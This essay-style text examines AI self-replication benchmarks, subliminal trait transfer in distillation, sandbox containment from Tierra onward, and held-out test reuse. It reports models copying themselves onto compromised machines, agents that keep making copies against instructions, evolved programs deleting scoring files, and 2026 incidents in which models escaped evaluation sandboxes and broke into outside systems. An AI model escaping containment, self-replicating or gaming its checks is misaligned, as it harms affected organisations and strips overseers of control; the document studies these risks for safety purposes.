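Researchers have tested whether AI systems can carry out the steps needed to replicate, but they haven't measured how many successors an escaped system would leave. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, a benchmark the institute introduced that year. These cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By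 summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. The leading models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access.

A 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks does not mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating, because a real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Four independent steps that each succeed 60 per cent of the time would all succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. The institute also says that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones and that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In *SOCK* (2025), a separate benchmark, eight models attempted replication tasks in a controlled environment and completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

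By 2026, newer models could break into a weakly protected computer and start a working copy of a model there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes tests of this ability by Palisade Research, an American organisation. The weights of GPT and Claude models are not public, so the researchers asked those models to install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

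| Model tested | Model it had to copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. But people had told the models to spread and had planted security flaws in the target computers, and real networks often have better protection. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI systems spreading on their own.

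The 81 per cent figure is Claude's success rate at installing Qwen, so the next generation would spread at Qwen's rate. In a branching process, the number of successors a copy leaves depends on both its success rate and how many attempts it can make before someone deletes it. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts leaves one successor on average if it can make three attempts, and more than one if it can make four. The speed of deletion therefore matters as much as the success rate, and in Palisade's fastest reported chain each new copy took less than an hour.

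The experiment also shows that withholding weights kept the GPT and Claude models from copying themselves, but not from copying an open model instead. According to external data that the UK AI Security Institute cites, open models lag behind proprietary ones by four to eight months, so an agent that can't take its own weights may still find a fairly capable substitute.

Most of these tests asked models to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents a task in which copying was useful but never mentioned. Each agent managed an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The agent could add copies of itself on a shared cluster of computers. Over ten trials, Qwen-2.5-72B made 66 copies and exceeded the number required in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never exceeded the number required. Both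 completed the task in every trial, so a test that measured only success would have missed the difference.

The researchers conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That wording is too strong for this task, because adding copies is a normal response to heavy demand and the agents were allowed to do it. The results are better evidence of waste than of self-preservation.

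In a follow-up test, the researchers told the agents not to use any cluster resources, which conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and o4-mini's copying rate fell from 90 per cent of trials to 20 per cent. But Qwen3-32B, running without its reasoning mode, still made copies in 90 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every trial. The exact rates are uncertain because each setting had ten trials, but the results give developers a good reason to enforce a limit in the software that creates copies rather than rely on an instruction.

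### Copying by other hands

Even if no AI system could copy itself, models would still multiply because people copy them. Companies redeploy models that customers like and train them further for particular purposes, which is called *fine-tuning*. They also use *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one of the most widely used techniques in language model development. A rule against self-copying doesn't cover these practices, since a person makes each decision.

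Eiben and his co-authors list human attachment to robots as one way robots could escape control. People respond to machines with feelings that evolved for other people and familiar animals. Someone might give a robot extra energy or let it reproduce because it has big eyes or makes pleasant sounds, and an operator who had grown fond of the robots might hesitate to use the kill switch. Selection would then favour those traits, even if no robot intended to charm anyone. A reproduction centre offers little protection if its staff respond to the robots in this way.

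The same can happen with language models, for example when an engineer keeps an extra copy of a favourite agent. During training, a developer can reduce this effect by having software allocate copies strictly by score. After release, customers decide which models to keep using, and their preferences influence which ones companies develop further. With open-weight models, the original developer can't limit the number of copies.

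### Traits that pass through training data

Distillation can transmit more than the developer meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and later studies describe the design of the experiment:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, by instruction or by fine-tuning.
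2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers.
3. They filter the answers to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

The student often acquired the teacher's preference, even though its new training data consisted only of numbers. Harmful dispositions could pass the same way. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, the models developers start from before fine-tuning.

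Their mathematical explanation depends on this shared starting point. In a simple case, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change, Δ. The teacher's outputs on any input then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. One small training step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether that brings them closer to the teacher's, multiply the step by Δ:

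**Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0**

The result can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's taste in animals. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument applies to a single small step. The argument also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. If the models start from different weights, the same change can have a different effect in each, and the argument fails.

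*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the student model mainly learns a "steering vector", a direction in its internal activity that shifts its behaviour towards the trait, and that this direction aligns with the teacher's. It is still unclear why some traits transfer and others don't.

Later experiments found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on the teachers' filtered number lists and controls on numbers from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than every control, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

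| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

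Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student could learn from the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even when the text never mentioned bears. In a related test that kept the probabilities for only a few words at each step, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced transfer.

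In some models, part of the hidden signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies. The random lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

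Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability. A company therefore can't use the figures to predict how much of a serious trait would pass through an ordinary distillation run. But the experiments do show that a student can pick up a trait even after every mention of it has been removed from the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted them.

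These results are especially relevant to selection-based training because the variants in a population often descend from one base model, and transfer is strongest between models that share a base. Suppose a developer deletes a variant for misleading its evaluators but trains the next generation on its solutions. That generation may inherit some of the tendency to mislead, even though the variant left no copies and no agent broke the replication limit. To cover this route, the limit would have to count training on a variant's outputs as reproduction. The lineage records that Rana and Singh recommend would then list a model's teachers as its parents, and a developer who deleted a variant would also have to withdraw its outputs from future training.

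## Confining selection to a sandbox

A replication limit works only where the developer can enforce it. Software that counts the copies on one computing cluster can't detect or delete a copy running on a rented machine elsewhere. Every other constraint has the same weakness, so developers try to keep variants inside a sandbox.

### Actions, copies and information

A sandbox has to hold actions, copies and information, and it can hold one of these while leaking another.

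Actions are whatever a variant does to files, machines or people. The most important boundary for selection is often inside the developer's own computers, between the variants and the software that scores them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers, including one about software that evolved repairs to faulty programs. The score measured how closely a repaired program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One variant had deleted the text files, and the scoring software gave full marks when there was nothing to compare the output with. The variant's rivals got perfect scores too, so the deletion gave it no advantage, but the researchers could no longer use the score to tell working programs from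 broken ones.

Copies include a variant's weights, code and notes. They can outlast the run, whether the variant or a person takes them out.

Information can leak in both directions. Test answers and clues that a test is taking place can enter the sandbox. Private data can get out, and so can a variant's traits if its outputs are used to train another model. Information is the hardest of the three to contain because the developer runs the process to get some of it out.

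### Ray's argument for Tierra

Ray first planned to run his self-copying programs directly on a personal computer. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray meant to isolate the machine, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. A careless or malicious person could still have moved the programs to another computer. A year earlier, a student's self-copying program, the Internet Worm, had caused havoc on the network even though it could not evolve. Because Ray's programs could evolve, selection would have favoured those that were hardest to eradicate.

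Two researchers at Los Alamos, Langton and Farmer, suggested that Ray simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one. Ray built Tierra this way. Its programs used a machine language that no real computer could run, so they would not work outside the simulation even if someone took them out on purpose.

In 1995 Ray wanted to extend Tierra across the internet. Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, asked volunteers to donate spare processor time on thousands of machines, among which the evolving programs could move freely. A section of the proposal called *Containment* explains why he thought this was safe:

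1. **Foreign code.** Tierran programs can run only on the virtual computer. On a real machine they are just data, like the numbers in a spreadsheet.
2. **Indirect communication.** A program never uses the real network itself. When it tries to send a message, the simulation software interprets the instruction and passes the message to another Tierra installation.
3. **A fixed boundary.** The simulation software does not evolve, so selection among the programs can't change it.
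4. **Limited traffic.** The software caps how much each program can send.

The *Network Tierra FAQ* describes a further precaution. If a program requested a move to a network address, the software substituted the closest matching address of a machine running Tierra, so no request could take the program to a computer outside the project.

Ray (1996) overstated the virtual system's security by calling it "absolute", because his argument assumes that the simulation software has no flaw through which a program could affect the real machine. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. *A network experiment* describes a test network that Ray assembled for a workshop, mainly for Shimomura to experiment with, though he chose not to during the workshop. Still, Ray's argument was a good one for Tierra. He noted that successful experiments in evolving machine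 code had generally used programs of under a hundred bytes, and blind mutation of such small programs was unlikely to find a flaw in the simulation software.

Much of the argument fails for present-day AI agents, because they write code in ordinary programming languages that run on ordinary computers. A developer can put an agent in a virtual machine, but that machine usually imitates a real one so that the agent can do useful work. Code that works inside it will often work outside too.

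Ray also compared Tierra to a mail program. He wrote that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data. Email has since become a common way to spread malicious software and steal passwords, because recipients open attachments and believe what they read. An agent's text can likewise have effects through the people and other agents who act on it.

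Tierran programs also could not detect that real machines or the real network existed, but a language model is trained on text about operating systems, networks and security flaws before it enters any sandbox.

Developers can still use other parts of Ray's design, such as routing all communication through software that the variants cannot change, restricting it to approved addresses, and capping its volume. But the software around a modern agent must do far more than Tierra's did, so there are more places for a flaw.

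### Why selection searches the boundary

If exploiting a flaw in the sandbox raises a variant's score, selection rewards it like any other improvement, and a large search will find even rare flaws. Suppose one new variant in a million exploits such a flaw. A population of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the flaw in any one generation. But over 1,000 generations the loop tests a million variants and has a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and over 5,000 generations the chance exceeds 99 per cent. If exploiting the flaw doubles the number of copies a variant leaves, its lineage can grow from one member in 1,000 to half the population in about ten generations.

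These figures assume blind mutation. A capable agent can look for flaws deliberately, which could make the first discovery much more likely.

However, selection favors variants that exploit a hole in the sandbox only if doing so raises their score. Developers can weaken this pressure by keeping test answers, scoring software and spare computing power off any machine that a variant might reach. To do this, they have to know what would be useful to a variant, which isn't always obvious.

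### An oscillator that worked as a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that used something in the laboratory that nobody had thought of as an input. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect in different patterns through electronic switches. A genetic algorithm generated the patterns, and the computer set up each one on the board and measured its output.

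The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Each circuit's score combined the strength of its signal with the accuracy and steadiness of its frequency:

**score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)**

Here a is the average strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k is a constant. For a perfectly steady signal, the frequency part of the score is highest at 25,000 cycles per second and a fifth lower at 20,000 or 30,000. Layzell rewarded strength even when the signal was only noise, because oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance and the search needed an easier first step.

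Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which apparently stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. These circuits used the board's printed metal tracks as an aerial and also made use of an open switch, although Layzell had meant only the transistors to be components.

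Layzell had guarded against one outside signal, the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 cycles per second. The score ignored frequencies of 60 or below, which excluded interference from the mains but not from the computers.

Earlier circuits had relied on the measuring equipment and stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution could exploit any physical feature of its surroundings that affects a circuit's behaviour.

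The radio evolved partly because the lax score rewarded noise, which made an amplifier worth evolving. It also let outside information leak into the experiment. A shielded room would have kept the radio signals out without any change to the score.

### A perfect landing in a faulty simulator

A simulation closes such channels by default. Bird and Layzell point out that its programmer must specify every way the surroundings can affect the system, so a simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves unless someone has programmed them. They regard this as a drawback for evolving new kinds of sensor, but it is an advantage for containment.

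But a simulation has its own flaws, and selection can exploit them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment from 1997 in which Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. In the simulation, an aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusted the pressure on the drums to slow the aircraft. The software scored well if it braked the aircraft quickly with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

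Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, which turned out to miscalculate very large forces. A force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The software had evolved to apply an enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero, so the landing seemed perfectly gentle.

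In this case the flaw was easy to notice because the results were too good. An exploit that raised the score by 5 per cent could have passed for ordinary progress. Moving from real surroundings to simulated ones removes many routes for outside influence, but developers then depend on the simulator being accurate in every situation that selection can reach, including ones no engineer would try.

### Leaving the sandbox

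Feldt's software could do no harm while it stayed in the simulator, but it was also useless there. A variant is valuable to its developer only once it, or something it has produced, leaves the sandbox. People then have to rely on whatever was selected there.

Ray faced this problem in his plan for the internet. In the *Harvest Time* section of the proposal, he explains that people would capture useful programs from the reserve and breed them to reduce "unruly wild behavior". They would then remove the programs' ability to copy themselves and turn off mutation, so that the programs could not evolve on customers' machines. But he adds that developers might make the programs faster by translating them into code that real computers could run directly. This would remove the barrier his containment argument mainly relies on, and safety would depend on the domestication having worked.

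Programs in the reserve would evolve to navigate a network, so Ray expected their most obvious use to be as independent network agents. That skill would make them worth selling, but it would also help them spread if their sterilisation failed.

Ray thought buyers would not need to understand the code. He argued that someone who raises a puppy as a guard dog can't inspect its brain but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Observing behavior this way is a reasonable check on whether a program does its job, but it is less informative about what the program will do in circumstances the buyer never tried.

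The conditions in a sandbox matter because selection fits variants to them. Bird and Layzell report that replacing one oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones changed its output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. They compare their circuits to organisms that live in unchanging surroundings and become specialised to them. A developer can vary the sandbox, for example by testing each circuit on several boards and at different temperatures, so that only designs that work in all these conditions score well. This takes more testing, and it covers only the variations that the developer thinks to include.

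A sandbox can also leave dangerous traits untouched. Suppose one variant in 20 would copy itself if it had a network connection. In a sandbox with no connection, the tendency never shows, so selection normally neither spreads nor removes it. Chance may change how common it is in any one population, but the winner of a run still has a 1-in-20 chance of having it. If a developer releases the winners of 20 separate runs, the chance that at least one has the tendency is about 64 per cent. The sandbox prevents harm during the runs, but once variants are released, the trait can affect which of them leave copies.

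### The incidents of July 2026

Current sandboxes also fail before anyone decides to release a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

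These incidents occurred while developers were evaluating how well models could attack computer systems, without the full safeguards that protect released models. The developers were not choosing which variants to copy, so the incidents don't show that selection had favoured escape. They are also weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. In a later test based on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

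The incidents also don't show AI systems trying to survive or spread. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its models went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". The sandboxes failed to contain actions and information, which is serious, but a self-sustaining population would need much more.

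The incidents do show that sandboxes at leading AI companies can fail in different ways. OpenAI's models got past controls that were in place. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although they had been told that they had none and that everything around them was a simulation. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The distinction is important for judging the models, but it wouldn't affect selection. If reaching the internet raised a variant's score, the variant would leave more copies whether it had broken through a barrier or found one missing.

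OpenAI also reports that during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the intrusion, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in the evaluation. Reinforcement learning adjusts one model instead of breeding from many, but it also strengthens whatever raises the score. The intrusion did not improve the evaluation score, so a developer who bred from the highest scorers in that evaluation would not have rewarded it. They might still have copied agents that had learned to probe their limits in earlier tasks, where doing so raised their scores.

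Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how many environments had the fault and what the models were doing in them, so it isn't a general rate of escape. But if the same rate applied to a selection process that scored a million variants, about 43 would escape.

### Stricter isolation and its costs

OpenAI says it is isolating its sandboxes further, restricting internet access and tightening control of model weights. It also wants its network defences to hold when one part fails, so that a single compromised service is not enough to give access to the internet. Two barriers that each fail in 1 per cent of attacks will both fail in only 0.01 per cent if their failures are independent, but the second adds no protection if both have the same flaw.

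Isolation works best for narrow tasks. A developer who wants a better oscillator or aircraft brake can run the whole search on computers with no network connection, using a fixed set of test problems. Only the finished design has to leave those computers. An engineer can build the circuit on a different board, or check the brake in a second simulator written by someone else, before anyone depends on the design.

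The output can be narrow too. Suppose a search produces a list of 20 numbers that set the pressure on the brake drums, each stored in four bytes, for a total of 80 bytes. The list is safe to move because the receiving software uses it only as pressure settings and never runs it as instructions. Its small size wouldn't be enough to make it safe, since self-copying programs can be tiny too, as in Tierra. This is Ray's first argument, which still holds wherever the output is only data. The settings can't start a copy of the system that found them, but they could still be bad, so the developer has to test them.

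These methods are much less suitable for general-purpose agents, which people want to install software, read current web pages, send messages and operate other companies' services. An offline copy of some web pages can replace the internet for certain tasks, but it soon goes out of date, and a simulated service may behave differently from the real one. Selection would then favour agents that exploit the imitation. Anthropic says the field needs to discuss how to weigh the added realism of testing with internet access against the added risk.

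Stricter isolation also slows development. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Restricting the sandbox to a narrow output helps the developer little if the product is the agent itself, because its weights and code must then leave the sandbox, and customers will run them on computers connected to the internet.

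## Held-out tests under repeated selection

Before releasing an agent, a developer needs a trustworthy estimate of how it will perform and behave. The agent's score in the selection loop is too high to use as that estimate, because the loop selected the agent for scoring well. A held-out test gives a fair estimate the first time it is used, but becomes less reliable as the developer uses its results to choose between variants.

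### Why the winner's score is too high

A variant's test score depends on its true accuracy, meaning the share of questions like those on the test that it would get right in the long run, and on luck in which questions the test included. If the developer chose the variant without looking at the test, the score matches its true accuracy on average. A developer who tests many variants and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that scored above its true accuracy by luck.

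Suppose 1,000 variants each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions. They all take the same 1,000-question test, and their errors are independent. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, is:

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points**

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should score about 55 per cent. On a fresh test it should score 50 per cent, because its higher score was due only to luck. Copying it will therefore not improve the next generation.

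Testing more variants makes the problem worse, but slowly. The best of a million such variants should score about 58 per cent. A longer test helps. With 4,000 questions, the best of 1,000 variants should score just under 53 per cent.

Real variants differ in ability, which makes selection more useful. If true accuracies varied around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer should get about 61 per cent and have a true accuracy of nearly 59 per cent. The score would overstate its ability by more than 2 points, but the developer would still have picked a good variant. A reused test can therefore still help developers choose between variants after it has stopped giving accurate estimates of their ability.

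The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" and bringing it out only at the end. If developers use test results to design new models, those models are not independent of the test data, and the usual statistical guarantee does not apply.

### Choices that build on earlier scores

The bias can be much larger when each choice builds on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions in which entrants submit lists of answers to yes-or-no questions and see only their scores. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

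1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 per cent.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept lists do.

Each kept list agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 1,000 questions, the combined list should score about 71 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the best single list. The combined list would still score 50 per cent on new questions. With k submissions and n questions, the error from picking the best of k fixed lists is proportional to √(log k / n), while this attack can produce an error proportional to √(k / n).

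People can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated data in which 10,000 attributes were unrelated to a randomly chosen label. They selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into one model. The model scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set, although no model could be expected to score above 50 per cent on new data. The held-out set could not expose the error because the researchers had already used it to choose the attributes.

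A genetic algorithm keeps high-scoring strings and joins parts of them, much as the attacker keeps and combines lucky lists. If the variants in a selection loop contain anything that works like a guess about an individual question, the loop can accumulate lucky guesses over many generations.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The Ladder works as follows:

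1. The software scores each new variant on the held-out test without showing the result to the developer.
2. It compares the result with the best score posted so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, such as 1 percentage point, the software posts it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, it posts the old best score again.

With a step of 1 point, the posted score can rise only about 100 times, however many variants the developer submits, so the developer learns little about individual questions. With a suitable step, the posted score will probably stay within an error proportional to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. There is no fixed limit on submissions, and the error grows very slowly as they increase.

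This guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a test would need about 350,000 questions to keep the posted score within 5 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, with 95 per cent confidence. The Ladder did much better than the guarantee in their experiments. In a simulation with 4,000 questions, the attack caused only about as much error as picking the best of many random lists. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as ordinary scoring.

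The Ladder can't remove the luck in picking the best of many variants. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if nobody uses earlier scores to design later submissions. In the example with 1,000 variants, a Ladder with 3-point steps would probably still report a score of 54 per cent.

The method also suits an evolving population poorly. The simplest version keeps one Ladder for each competitor and assumes that nobody has more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for M accounts is roughly proportional to M / ε³, where ε is the acceptable error. A developer who kept a separate Ladder for each of 50 lineages would therefore need about 50 times as many questions as for one. Blum and Hardt also describe a version with one Ladder for each rank, which doesn't need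 the assumption about accounts.

A single Ladder gives no separate score to a variant that fails to beat the record, but selection often needs scores for variants that are not the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, also uses lower-scoring agents as parents. A single Ladder is therefore better suited to checking whether a search is making progress than to choosing all the parents.

### The reusable holdout

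Dwork and colleagues' method uses the held-out set to check whether scores in the selection loop can be trusted. Adapted to a population of variants, it works like this:

1. The software calculates each variant's average score on the loop's own tasks and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the software reports the loop score.
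3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing facts about a database without revealing much about any one entry. Here it prevents the developer from learning much about any one held-out question. If the held-out set is large enough, every answer the software gives will probably be within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of variants the software can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out questions, as long as the number of variants that overfit the loop's tasks grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out questions.

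These are also worst-case results, and Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use. Their simulation used less demanding settings, with a threshold of 4 points, and the method still prevented the false 63 per cent result. In a second simulation, it found attributes that did predict the label.

Selection tends to use up the budget. In the example with 1,000 variants, the winner scored 55 per cent in the loop and would score about 50 on the held-out set. This 5-point gap exceeds a 4-point threshold, so checking the winner would usually use one unit of the budget. A loop that produced such a winner every generation would use up a budget of 100 in roughly 100 generations. The method works best when most improvements are real, but the developer can't assume they are.

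Both methods assume that the test questions are independent draws from one source. Coding benchmarks often take many questions from a few software projects, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent questions. The methods also assume that the developer gets no information from the test except the reported scores. If an agent copies the questions into its notes during a test, or its logs become training data for its successors, the guarantees fail, however few scores the software reports.

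### How much harm reuse has done

Before 2019, researchers had good reason to worry about these results, because they had spent years comparing models on the same few test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested a wide range of models.

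On the new tests, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop on a new test of 10,000 images. If repeated selection on the old tests had inflated the scores, later models, developed after more rounds of testing, should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The remaining explanation was that the new images were slightly harder, and when the researchers used only the easiest ones, ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

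In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of a test during the competition, while their scores on the other part decide the final ranking. The two scores usually matched closely, and even among the best entries, any overfitting was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

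One exception was a competition with a public test of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people, so they were far from independent. In a third, the data was not split into two comparable parts.

In more recent work, too, the damage is often limited. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" that reuse had done so little harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for good training settings, which resemble selection loops more closely than human research does. Overfitting to the validation score caused no loss in about 60 per cent of runs but some loss in the other 40 per cent or so, so a developer can't assume that any particular search is safe.

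Similarity between models explains part of this. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that an average pair of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their errors were independent. When models fail on the same questions, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so the best model's score is less inflated by luck.

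The figures from Mania and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.6 between models' errors. With that correlation, the best of the 1,000 variants in the example should score about 53 per cent instead of 55. Variants copied from a few parents with small changes might be even more alike. Blum and Hardt suggest that the harm may also be limited because researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

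These studies are good evidence that repeated comparison alone often does little harm when tests are large. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, which, unlike image classifiers, may be able to look up the answer to a test question or change their behaviour because they suspect a test.

### Undisclosed attempts on a public leaderboard

Reuse does more harm when developers can hide their unsuccessful attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The data covered two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. The study found that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

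If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score should be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each provider to a few private variants at once, such as three. The best of three would be only about 0.85 standard errors too high, and readers could use the published scores to correct for the remaining bias.

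Companies whose models appeared in more comparisons also collected more user prompts and votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model had become better at that kind of test, so a fresh set of Arena prompts might not show whether its general ability had improved. A developer would need a different kind of test to measure that.

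Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study discloses that some of them had submitted models. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to run a site that became important so quickly.

### Flawed questions and leaked answers

A test can be misleading even if nobody picks the best of many attempts. Its questions may be flawed, so correct work fails or bad work passes. Its answers may also have leaked, so a model can reproduce them from its training data or find them.

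Two OpenAI audits found many flawed questions in popular coding tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 500 problems that software engineers had already checked. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of leaked answers.

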